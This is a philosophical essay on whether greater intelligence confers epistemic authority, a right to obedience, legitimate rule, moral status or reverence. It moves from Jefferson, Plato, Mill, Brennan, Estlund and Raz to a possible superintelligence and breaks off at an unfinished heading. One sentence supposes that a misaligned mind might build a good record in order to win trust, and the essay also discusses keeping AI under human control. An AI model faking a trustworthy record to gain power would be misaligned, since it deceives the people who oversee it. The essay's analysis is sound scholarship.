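# Whether superior intelligence gives a right to authority, obedience or reverence

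## What is being claimed when intelligence is said to give authority

Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether the ablest people should govern the rest. That dispute rests on the simpler question of whether greater intelligence alone gives a mind a right to rule others, or a claim to their obedience or reverence. Thomas Jefferson answered part of this question in two sentences of a letter to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop and opponent of slavery who had sent him a book on the literature of Black authors. Jefferson wrote the letter on 25 February 1809, a week before he left the presidency.

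### Jefferson's letter to Grégoire

In Query 14 of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, published in the 1780s, Jefferson had advanced "as a suspicion only" that Black people were "inferior to the whites in the endowments both of body and mind". Grégoire's book answered with counter-examples. Monticello, the museum at Jefferson's estate, lists the 1810 English translation in its catalogue of his library. The translation describes the lives and works of fifteen Black and mixed-race people "distinguished in Science, Literature and the Arts".

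In a polite reply, the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Gregoire (1809)*, Jefferson claimed that nobody wished more sincerely than he did to see his doubts about Black people's abilities refuted. He conceded that he had formed these doubts in his own state, where Black people had little chance to develop their abilities. But he wrote that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Isaac Newton was "superior to others in understanding", he argued, but "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others".

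In these two sentences, Jefferson denies both that having less talent reduces a person's rights and that having more talent extends a person's rights over others. His argument is strong mainly because it holds whatever the facts about talent turn out to be. If he had argued that Black people deserved freedom because they were as able as white people, their freedom would have depended on each new piece of evidence about ability, and he doubted the evidence.

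Jefferson did not quite keep to this. At the end of the letter he thanked Grégoire for examples of "respectable intelligence", which he expected to help in "hastening the day of their relief". If talent is no measure of rights, it is hard to see why the examples should matter to anyone's release. On a charitable reading, Jefferson was predicting how public opinion would move, not saying what anyone was owed, and his prediction may well have been right.

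Jefferson was harsher about the evidence in private. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*, he attributed Grégoire's collection to "credulity" and wrote that it proved less than people already knew from the case of Benjamin Banneker, a Black astronomer and almanac-maker. He also suspected that a white neighbour had helped Banneker with the almanacs, and judged from a letter that Banneker had "a mind of very common stature indeed". He described his reply to Grégoire as "a very soft answer" and insisted that he had only ever expressed a doubt.

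Jefferson also held people in slavery. Monticello puts the number at 607 over his lifetime, of whom he sold or gave away more than 100. He freed seven men, two while he lived and five by his will, and by Monticello's account all seven were skilled tradesmen. His own suspicions supplied the premise he would have needed to claim that superior understanding entitled him to own other people. He rejected that inference in writing but kept people enslaved anyway, which reflects badly on his conduct but does not make the inference sound.

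Newton is a better example than Jefferson perhaps intended, because he did have power over others for part of his life. As Warden of the Royal Mint from 1696, he pursued counterfeiters. That power came with a Crown appointment, and a less intelligent man in the same post would have had the same power. This suggests a test for any claim that intelligence gives authority, which is to see whether the authority changes when only the intelligence varies and the office, the election, the contract and the good record stay fixed.

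### Five claims that people run together

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason, predict and find effective means to ends. The ends need not be good, so a poisoner may be as intelligent as a physician. Some writers prefer a richer sense of the word, in which a truly intelligent person is also wise and just. "The most intelligent should rule" sounds much more plausible in that sense, but a mind's performance at mathematics or strategy would then not be enough to show that it was intelligent. The more interesting question is what follows from intelligence in the first sense.

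Jefferson's remark about Newton rejects lordship over persons and property. It leaves Newton's claims about optics untouched, and those deserved belief. When somebody says that a smarter being should have authority over us, they could have any of the following in mind:

- We should believe it. A being has epistemic authority on a matter when it knows so much more than others that they have reason to believe what it says about that matter. An accountant may have this on tax and lack it on marriage.
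- We should obey it. Practical authority is a right to direct what others do, such that they have a duty to comply. A police officer directing traffic has it, and drivers must stop at her raised hand even if one of them is a traffic engineer who can see that she is making the jam worse.
- It may rule us by force. Anyone strong enough can make others comply. Legitimacy is the moral standing that makes an exercise of power rightful and not merely effective. A hijacker controls the aircraft without it.
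- It matters more than we do. Moral status is how much a being's interests and claims count morally in their own right, apart from its usefulness to anyone else.
- We should revere it. Reverence is an attitude of awe and submission that goes beyond admiring an ability. A chess player can study a stronger player's endgames with delight and feel nothing of the kind.

Obedience and deference are also easy to confuse. Obedience is doing something because one was told to, whatever one thinks of its merits. Deference is choosing to let another's judgement replace one's own on a question, while remaining free to stop. A driver who follows satellite navigation through an unfamiliar town is deferring to it. Following it does not give her a duty to turn left, and she will drive on if she sees that the road on the left has flooded. Much of what looks like obedience to clever people or clever machines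 is deference of this kind, and it is not evidence of a right to command so long as people can stop deferring when they like.

### A physician and a patient who refuses

The separation is easiest to see when one person knows far more than the other and nobody disputes it. Suppose the best diagnostician alive examines a man with an infected foot. She tells him that he will probably die within weeks without an amputation, and that with one he can expect to live another twenty years. The man, an adult, understands the explanation and can repeat it correctly, but he refuses the amputation.

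He ought to believe her. If he tells his friends that the foot will heal on its own, he is mistaken, and her record is reason enough to think so, even for people who cannot read the scans. But her epistemic authority covers only what will happen to him under each option. It is not obviously a medical question whether living twenty years with one foot is worth more to him than living a few weeks with both.

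A patient does not have to do as his doctor says just because she knows better. He may be foolish to refuse treatment, but he has not disobeyed anybody, because she gave him advice and asked for his permission on a consent form. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring "she is in charge" from "she knows better" the expert/boss fallacy.

She also may not sedate him and operate. Even if the operation would go perfectly and he would live the twenty years, common-law courts treat surgery on a competent adult who has refused it as battery. Permission to use force is also separate from a right to obedience. A man who has promised to visit a friend has a duty to go, but the friend may not drag him there. A passer-by may pull a stranger out of the path of a bus without having any right to give the stranger orders.

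The physician's life also does not count for more than the patient's. If both arrived at an emergency room after the same car crash and only one operating theatre was free, some people would treat her first because she would go on to save others. That reason concerns her future patients, and it would not apply if she had retired last week, even though she would be just as brilliant.

The patient may admire the doctor's skill at reading scans and be grateful for her time, but her skill gives him no reason to revere her, in the sense of submitting to her in awe.

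Someone could fairly complain that this case is too easy, since the man's refusal harms nobody but himself. If he had a dangerous infectious disease and refused to isolate, most people would accept some force, but they would justify it by the danger to others together with a public health law. An official of ordinary intelligence can sign the isolation order, and a brilliant physician who does not hold the office cannot. If the man were unconscious, the brilliant surgeon could operate without asking, but so could an average one, because he would be unable to decide for himself.

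A person who understands a choice well enough to make it has met the threshold for competence, and still meets it when his doctor is cleverer than he is. Adults overrule a three-year-old who runs into the road because the child does not understand the danger, and this reason would hold even if the adult were not very intelligent. A defender of rule by the intelligent might argue that some minds could be so far above ours that we would be like small children beside them. That comparison needs the further claim that there are choices about our own lives that no human adult could understand well enough to make. This may be true of some choices, but a gap in intelligence does not establish it by itself.

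Each of the last four claims needs a premise that the belief claim does not supply, though this does not prove that they are false in every case. The claim to obedience needs the premise that knowing best what people should do gives a right to tell them to do it. Rule by force needs the further premise that whoever knows best may impose the right course on people who refuse it. The claim to higher moral status assumes that interests matter more when the mind that has them is more capable, and the claim to reverence assumes that ability deserves awe whatever ends it serves. Philosophers have defended versions of several of these premises, and each has to be assessed separately.

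### Why people now ask this about machines

For most of this argument's history, the superior mind was a gifted human being, a god or a thought experiment. By late 2026, AI systems had done some things that the best humans had not. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that one version of the model beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, in which AI agents had up to twelve hours to improve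 working programs.

The same systems are much weaker elsewhere, though the evidence for this is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of the field, judged in *AI #196* (2026) that they remain "remarkably bad" at writing. Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed only 18.5% of the tasks on a legal benchmark and 35.8% on one for business operations, according to Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Noeri sells a competing product, and its figures don't compare the model with lawyers or managers.

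Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, claimed more than this record supports. He told a conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that AI was now mostly smarter than the best scientists, as the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos reported in *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026). The Bulgarian site Dir.bg, in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, objected that he gave no concrete evidence and that researchers find many AI-produced proofs extremely hard to understand. Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive task, so a system that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis but still writes badly is not yet superintelligent.

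Mathematicians checked the proof themselves rather than trusting Claude. Alpöge had released it as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check an argument step by step. Dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. People who believe the proof do so because of checks that would have worked equally well on a proof by a mediocre student. Most advice about how to live or govern can't be checked that way, so anyone who believed it would have to rely on the adviser's record.

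The companies building these systems have begun to treat the matter as a practical one. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarised the argument that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose aims match what people want of it, could slip beyond human control. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz reported a growing recognition that strong forces would push people to hand decisions over once such a mind existed, which he opposes doing.

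In its proposal, OpenAI assumes that people have a right to keep control and considers how they could do so. Anyone who believes that greater intelligence gives a right to rule must reject that assumption and regard the proposed limits as a way of keeping the rightful ruler from power.

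## The argument that those who know best should rule

Plato believed that democratic Athens was keeping its rightful rulers, the philosophers, from power. Few people defend his conclusion today, but several philosophers defend epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to those who know more. They base the claim to power on knowledge, and treat greater intelligence as a way of getting it. If they are right, a mind that understood politics far better than any human would have a strong claim to govern.

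### Ruling as a craft

Plato, in the *Republic*, describes a ship whose master is taller and stronger than anyone else on board, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and a poor navigator. The master stands for the people. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation and they insist that it can't be taught. They beg the master for the helm, and kill or throw out any rivals he listens to. Then they drug him, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise anyone who helps them get round the master as a fine navigator, and call the man who has studied the winds, seasons and stars a useless star-gazer.

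Much of Plato's argument still holds. Steering a ship and gaining control of the helm are different skills, and his true pilot has time only for steering. When people compete for power by persuading a badly informed public, the winners will be good at persuading but may be bad at governing.

Plato treats ruling as a craft, like navigation or medicine. A sick person, rich or poor, goes to the physician, and Plato argues that people who need governing should likewise go to someone who knows how to govern. He thinks it is unnatural for a pilot to beg the sailors to let him steer.

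The comparison leaves out who chooses the destination. A pilot can know the stars without knowing whether the cargo should go to Egypt or to Sicily, and the owner normally decides that. The sick man also chooses to go to the physician, and he may refuse the treatment.

Plato would reply that philosophers also know which goals are right, because long training has taught them what is good. But this bases the right to rule on knowledge of the good rather than on intelligence. Plato himself thought that the most gifted people turn out worse than others if they are badly educated. He wrote that great crimes come from vigorous natures spoiled by a bad upbringing, and that weak natures never do anything great, whether good or evil.

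### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have more than one. He accepted that a person may follow his own opinion over another person's in a matter that concerns only himself, "however much wiser the other may be", so he would have let the man with the infected foot refuse his amputation.

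Mill's argument for giving wiser people extra votes applies to decisions that people share. If two people with a joint interest in a business disagree, one must give way to the other. Mill thinks it is obviously more unjust for the wiser to give way to the more ignorant than the reverse. He sees national affairs as a joint business of this kind, except that nobody has to give way completely, because the state can count everyone's opinion and give wiser people's opinions more weight.

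John Stuart Mill admitted that nobody can reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought rough tests would work for large groups. He wrote that a foreman is generally more intelligent than an ordinary labourer, and a banker more intelligent than a tradesman. People who had done such work successfully for about three years might get two or more votes, as might university graduates. He rejected property as a test, except as a stopgap, because luck has so much to do with who gets rich. He also insisted on voluntary examinations, so that even the poorest person in the country could earn the extra votes by proving his ability.

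*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant plural voting to last, though many interpreters have taken it for a temporary measure to ease the move to universal suffrage. Mill's text supports the paper's reading, since he calls equal voting "in principle wrong".

Mill argued that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else together, because they would then pass laws for their own benefit. He observed that people whom nobody can resist are usually too pleased with their own opinions to listen to criticism. He wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". A ruler that no one could outvote or overrule would break this condition, however much it knew.

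### Brennan's right to a competent decision

Jason Brennan gives the most forceful modern version in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), which starts from a defendant's complaint about a bad jury. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and that the state may not enforce it. The defendant could complain even if the verdict was correct, or if the same jurors had judged all their other cases well.

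Brennan derives from this what he calls the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. He thinks the principle applies to voters as much as to jurors, because voters choose the people who control the police, the army and the central bank. In a 2016 wording that Munn quotes, Brennan presents the principle as a presumption and adds that decision-makers must act in good faith, so a brilliant jury that convicted out of malice would fail his test.

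His remedy is to require citizens to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before voting. He suggests trying it first in one American state, such as New Hampshire. He concedes that a party in power might use the exam to exclude its opponents, and that the countries that most need an exam would run it worst. For example, he would trust Denmark more than Italy to design a good one, though he thinks Italy needs it more. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* adds that restricting the vote cannot guarantee that the remaining voters will decide competently.

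The jury comparison is good, but it may support a different remedy. American courts draw potential jurors at random from the adult population and remove those who show bias or certain kinds of incompetence. They then make the rest hear the evidence and both sides' arguments. Much of a jury's competence comes from this procedure, and voters don't go through anything similar.

### Three premises

Brennan reports that David Estlund, the philosopher who named the expert/boss fallacy, finds three assumptions behind most defences of epistocracy. In plain terms, the argument runs:

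1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over those who know less.

The conclusion of the argument is that those who know best should rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) discusses a more extreme version in which only a small elite knows the answers.

Some democrats reject the argument's premise that political questions have right answers, claiming that they are matters of personal preference. That may be true of the colours of a flag, but it is hard to believe of monetary policy, since a central bank's mistakes can turn a recession into a depression that nearly everyone involved wanted to avoid. People who think slavery was unjust also believe that at least one political question had a right answer while the public was still divided over it.

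The claim is modest, though. Some questions have several acceptable answers, such as which side of the road to drive on, and nobody can know best about those. Others require choosing between two good things. Brennan imagines a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, running against one who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. There may be a right choice between them, but a voter could understand economics perfectly and still not know what it is.

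### Whether anyone knows enough to rule

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, called rule by a qualified elite "guardianship". In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he wrote that guardians would need to know what is good for the public and how to bring it about. They would also need virtue, by which he meant the ability and the will to pursue that good. A physicist can say how many people a warhead would kill, and a strategist may be able to estimate how likely a threat is to prevent a war. Neither is an expert on how many deaths a government may risk for its country's independence.

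In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko finds three arguments against guardianship in Dahl's work. The first is that ordinary people are no less competent than any elite on moral questions. The second is that an elite that did know the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled it. The third is that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three and replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

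This reply is probably true of individuals, and it weakens Dahl's claim about moral competence, but it weakens his other two claims much less. Even if a tenth of the population were wiser and kinder than everyone else, somebody would have to identify them, and they would have to stay kind once nobody could remove them from power.

A superintelligence would further weaken Dahl's case but not destroy it. It would far surpass any human at finding means to an end, but that would not guarantee that it knew which ends are good or had the will to pursue them.

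Picking the right ruler would be even harder if the candidates included a superintelligence. People can judge a surgeon by asking other surgeons, but no human would be a superintelligence's peer. They could still judge it by results, and twenty years of clean water and falling crime would be some evidence in its favor. But a mind with bad aims that still needed people's trust would have strong reason to produce the same record.

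Another objection accepts that some individuals know more than others but denies that the best of them judge better than a large group. Aristotle compared the many to dinner guests who each bring a dish, and whose meal can be better than one that a single person pays for. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly between two options, and the voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

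Thomas Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015) compares an enlightened despot who gets a decision right 98% of the time with voters who are each right only 52% of the time. Once there are more than 2,633 voters, their majority vote is more likely to be right than the despot. By the same calculation, a small town with more than roughly 8,600 such voters could in principle do better than a superintelligence that was right 99.99% of the time.

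The theorem's effect is equally strong when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 48% of the time, a group of 2,633 will choose correctly in only about 2% of cases. Voters also read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, which violates the assumption that they judge independently. Mulligan doubts that real democracies meet the theorem's conditions, and notes that people have less reason to inform themselves as their own vote matters less.

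The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on diversity than on numbers in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She draws on a theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page about groups searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each member improves on the current solution until he gets stuck, and then another member takes over. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen group can do better, because somebody usually sees a step the others missed. Landemore concludes that including everyone is the safest policy, since nobody can tell in advance whose point of view will help with the next problem.

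This is a good argument against handing power to a few hundred professors who went to the same universities, but it is much weaker against a superintelligence. Hong and Page assume that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution. A mind that almost always found it for some class of problems would gain little from human help with them. It would still need to learn from a farmer how a new tax had affected her farm, but a ruler can ask people questions without giving them any power.

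So Landemore's claim probably fails if the gap in ability is large enough. It seems safest to grant that a superintelligence would know better than people, at least on questions about means, and to ask what would follow.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Estlund thinks that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority without a further principle. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online debate journal, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He then considered an obvious principle, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. On that principle, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism is true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to settle it. Estlund finds this implausible, and he thinks it is no more plausible for economists.

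On a weaker reading, superior knowledge gives people who already have the right to fill a post an excellent reason to choose someone for it. Airlines hire pilots on this basis, but an unemployed pilot who knows more than the captain may not take over the plane. Plato's example of the patient at the physician's door supports this weaker reading. The claim that a superintelligence has a right to rule whether or not anyone appointed it depends on the stronger reading.

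Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority*, published in Cato Unbound, that majorities boss people around too. He argued that a panel of economists that stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the voters more than bossing the voters. He added that if it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to rule them without knowing better. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses*, also in Cato Unbound, that majorities are bosses and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" is a good enough answer, even from someone who does know best.

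Caplan is right that being more numerous is no better a qualification for ruling than being better informed. But this shows only that majority rule needs a justification, and it doesn't justify rule by the economists. A democrat can justify majority rule without appealing to the majority's size. Everyone who has to live under a decision has a claim to share in making it, and counting each person's vote once is a fair way to respect those claims when they conflict.

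Mill would answer that somebody has to give way in a shared decision, and that it should be the person with the worse judgement. This is the best argument for inferring authority from knowledge, but it relies on more than knowledge. The two people in his example both already have a stake in the decision, and wisdom only determines how much weight each of them gets. If two neighbours disagree about the hedge between their gardens, a famous botanist across town gets no vote, even though she knows more about hedges than either of them. Similarly, Mill would have given a British banker extra votes in a British election, but none to a cleverer banker in Paris.

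Mill also infers too quickly that a better opinion should carry a weightier vote. He claims that a country with equal votes declares ignorance and knowledge to be worth the same. But two heirs who inherit equal shares of a house have an equal say in whether to sell it, and nobody takes this to mean that they know equally much about property prices.

### Who has to accept the expert

Joseph Raz's theory is one attempt to supply the missing principle. In it, an authority earns its standing by helping people act on reasons they already have. Estlund's own principle restricts who may hold power. He holds that no one has authority or legitimate coercive power over another without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. He explained on Cato Unbound that qualified views exclude those that are crazy or vicious but include many that are simply mistaken. Even if Catholicism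 is true, a sensible Protestant could reject it as a reason to obey Catholics.

Experts in governing face the same problem, because sensible people disagree about who they are. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, the political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick contrast governing with flying, where reasonable people can agree on who is qualified and nobody objects to exams for airline pilots.

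Estlund also raises what he calls the demographic objection to rule by any educated group. Education may improve people's political judgement, but the educated may also share other traits that make it worse. In many countries they are richer and whiter than everyone else, and their judgement may be biased as a result. Researchers can correct for known sources of bias such as race and income, but there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. Estlund thinks it is enough for his objection that a reasonable person could fear the educated would govern worse, and he does not claim that they would.

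His example is the literacy tests of the segregated American South, which kept the people who knew most about the region's worst injustice out of politics. Mulligan answers that officials designed those tests to be almost impossible, so they are poor evidence about honest tests. He adds that Louisiana's voters chose segregation and that its university professors might have chosen better. But Louisiana had by then excluded most of its Black citizens from the electorate, which weakens his point.

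Caplan suspected that Estlund's requirement was circular. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he called the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious" and asked how wrong a majority could be before it counted as unreasonable. Estlund admits that the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views needs more work, but he does not use popularity to draw it. A view that almost nobody holds can be qualified, and any justification for power must then be acceptable to the few who hold it too.

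Mulligan's objection is more serious. He argues that an objection to epistocracy is unsound if it would also rule out democracy, and that the demographic objection would. A reasonable person could fear that ordinary voters' biases outweigh the wisdom of crowds. Caplan provides some evidence for this, finding that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and foreign trade. Mulligan also cites studies which found that racial prejudice lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. If an untested suspicion is enough to rule out government by the educated, the much better evidence of voters' biases ought to rule out democracy.

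Estlund had tried to answer this in advance by treating equal voting as a default that needs less justification. He argued that the majority changes from one issue to the next, whereas unequal voting formally and permanently puts some people under the rule of others. Mulligan replies that the natural default would be no government, and that police officers and federal agencies already rule people who have little say over them.

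Landa and Pevnick also reject the idea that democracies avoid ruling relationships, since elected officials can govern largely as they like between elections. They doubt that taking turns makes unequal power acceptable. In their example, a country gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. The voters would change with each test, but reasonable people could still object to having them as rulers. They think well-designed elections can select able people and give them reasons to learn the job. Citizens would then get competent government without agreeing on a definition of competence, and they could remove officials who disappointed them.

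Mulligan's argument succeeds against the vaguest form of the demographic objection, which requires no evidence of the hidden bias. But by his own account it shows only that one attempt to rule out epistocracy fails. Even if Estlund gave up the acceptability requirement, experts would still have to explain why knowing better gives them authority over others.

The requirement might also be no obstacle if the knower were a superintelligence. Brennan points out that no reasonable person could object to a voter exam if there were indisputable evidence that it picked out the competent. Perhaps a superintelligence could one day prove its political competence as conclusively. But the physician had no authority over her patient even though nobody disputed what she knew about the infected foot. Likewise, in shared matters, undisputed knowledge does not cancel the claims of people who already have a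 stake.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund overlooks some plausible forms of epistocracy and so does not rule them all out. His own reason for denying that greater expertise always justifies greater authority is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose that a town has to save water in a drought. A panel of hydrologists picks the best scheme that it can enforce with fines. Residents meeting in an assembly have better options, because they will stick to a scheme they chose themselves. Although they pick only the second-best of these, the town saves more water than it would under the panel's scheme.

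This depends on the facts of each case, and a superintelligence might be so good at designing schemes that they were usually better than the alternatives. But it could never give people a policy that they had decided on for themselves. How much that matters depends on how much people value making their own decisions.

### Excluding the incompetent

Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule, but he argues that epistocrats never needed to claim that it does. He replaces the third premise with what he calls the anti-authority tenet, which holds that when some citizens are ignorant, unreasonable or incompetent about politics, this justifies not granting them political authority over others. As he explained in a 2011 comment on Econlib, this means only that certain people should not have power, not that certain others should.

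In Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan found this clearer and more convincing than his own earlier attempt. This argument escapes the expert/boss fallacy by giving up the claim that knowledge confers authority. The voters who passed Brennan's exam would be entitled to vote because they were citizens and nothing disqualified them. The principle also sets only a minimum standard, so a citizen who passed easily would have no more authority than one who barely passed.

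A defender of rule by superintelligence could argue that the minimum standard of competence for ruling rises as better decision-makers appear. A surgeon who was competent in 1850 would be a danger to patients today. Once a mind existed that made far fewer mistakes about war and money, no human would meet that standard, and leaving those decisions to human voters might come to look like negligence.

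Brennan's scheme was tolerable because almost anyone could qualify to vote with enough effort, which is how he answers Estlund's worry about permanent subjection. Mill made the same promise to the poor. Neither could promise this to people living under a superintelligence, because no amount of study would bring them up to its level. Brennan also says that his principle leaves open whether there should be any bosses at all, so it would not put the machine in charge.

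Brennan's own discussion of voter exams suggests an easier way to avoid negligence. He describes a woman called Sally who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. He thinks relying on her sister might make Sally a competent voter. If so, people who took good advice from a superintelligence could also vote competently, and they would keep their votes.

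## Whether people owe obedience to a better judge

Sally votes as her well-informed sister advises, but she may ignore the advice whenever she likes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, however, thought that people sometimes have a duty to do as a better judge tells them. His theory is probably the best argument that superior judgement can give someone authority, because it bases authority on helping people do what they already have reason to do.

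### Raz's service conception

In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody can have a duty to obey. He held that a rational person must always act on her own judgement of right and wrong, and that she fails to do so when she does something only because someone told her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) presents Raz's theory as a reply to Wolff. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another person's. He admits that his answer relies on very few ideas and may look too thin.

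Raz calls his answer the service conception, because he thinks an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs. His main claim is the normal justification thesis. To show that one person has authority over another, we normally have to show that the second would act better on the reasons he already has by treating the first person's directives as binding than by following those reasons on his own.

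Suppose a mountain guide leads a party across a glacier. Each climber already has reasons to get home alive and not to drag the others into a crevasse. If a novice is more likely to do both by following the guide's instructions than by picking her own route, the guide has authority over her on the glacier, but not over her religion or her savings. He may also have no authority over another climber who knows the glacier as well as he does. Raz accepted that authority varies in this way between people and subjects, and for the same reason he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims over everyone in its territory.

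The guide's directives should reflect the climbers' own reasons. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. If the guide chose a longer route because he was paid by the hour, he would be serving himself, and that would give the climbers no duty to follow him.

Raz also claims that a directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, which he calls pre-emption. If the novice thinks the snow looks firmer on the left, she shouldn't weigh this against the guide's order to go right, because he has already looked at the snow and judged it better than she can. If she weighed it again, she would be back to relying on her own weaker judgement.

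Pre-emption has limits. An employee who thinks another task would be more efficient should still do the one his manager assigned. But he may refuse if the task is dangerous or immoral, because the manager's authority doesn't extend to setting those reasons aside.

Some critics think it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. If the novice can see that the guide is about to lead her into a crevasse, she should stop. Raz agreed that people should make exceptions when a directive is clearly wrong. He thought that if they looked only for clear mistakes, they could avoid reconsidering every directive and still benefit from following a better judge.

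His last qualification matters most for any claim to rule. For some choices, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. *The Service Conception* calls this the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alf, whom a team of government psychologists could direct towards better friends than he would choose on his own. Even if they were right about every friend, it could still be better for Alf to choose his own.

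### An adviser who is right nine times in ten

How much a person gains by following a better judge is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a woman manages a wood with a public footpath. She has to decide, for each of 100 trees, whether to fell it before it falls on somebody. Left to herself, she decides correctly 60 times in 100. An adviser decides correctly 90 times in 100, and the two make their mistakes independently of each other. On average, their decisions would divide like this:

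| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 54 | 6 |
| She is wrong | 36 | 4 |

They disagree about 42 trees, and the adviser is right about 36 of those. If she follows him every time, she gets 90 trees right instead of 60. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 75.

She could do better still by overruling him only about the six trees where she is right and he is wrong, but she would have to know which six they are. If she overrules him on ten disputed trees chosen at random, she will probably be right about only one or two of them, and her total will fall to about 83. Overruling him helps only if she is right more than half the time in the cases she picks. This supports Raz's advice to stick to clear cases. A case might be clear because, for example, she has put her arm into a hollow trunk that the adviser has seen only from the path.

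These assumptions satisfy the normal justification thesis, because she already has reason to keep the path safe and not to destroy healthy trees, and she does much better at both by following him. But this result depends on what we assume about him and the choice.

**His aims may differ from hers.** Suppose he sells the timber, and for some trees he recommends the opposite of what he thinks is best for the wood. He will then be right about only one in ten of those trees. If he does this with more than 37 of the 100 trees, she would do better to ignore him. Making him cleverer would not help her with those trees, because if he never made a mistake, every dishonest recommendation would be wrong. So his better judgment gives her a reason to follow him only if his aims are close enough to hers.

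**She may have no way to check his record.** She would learn little by comparing his answers with her own, because they would agree on only 58 trees in 100. She would agree with a perfect adviser on 60, and with one who tossed a coin on 50. An adviser who flattered her by repeating her own opinions would look best. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as cutting down some trees and looking inside. If he was right about 18 of 20 felled trees, she could be fairly confident in him, because someone no better than her would do that well less than once in 250 attempts.

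Governments rarely get evidence this good, because they can't start the same war 20 times or see what would have happened if they had stayed out of it. It is also unclear whether an adviser whom nobody can check has authority in Raz's sense. One reading of his theory requires a person to be justified in believing that she would do better by following the directives, while another requires only that she would in fact do better. The second reading allows for authorities that nobody has any grounds to recognise, so it is little help to someone deciding whom to follow.

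**The adviser may also be a better judge of whom people should marry.** Suppose he predicts which couples will be happy, and is right 90 times in 100 while the people themselves are right 60 times. These are the same figures as for the trees, but very few people would conclude that they had a duty to marry whomever he named. They might still want his opinion, and a woman who learned from him that her fiancé had beaten his last two wives would be foolish to ignore the warning. But part of the value of a marriage is that the two people chose each other, and the adviser can't provide that, however well he chooses.

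Raz gives no formula for how much deciding for oneself is worth, and a lot depends on whether political choices are more like the tree example or the marriage example. Setting the maximum load for a bridge looks like the tree example, while deciding whether a country should have an official religion looks more like the marriage example, because citizens have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own priorities. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. If he is right, a superintelligence could satisfy Raz's thesis on bridge loads and still have no authority over much of what parliaments decide.

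### Whether the adviser may demand compliance

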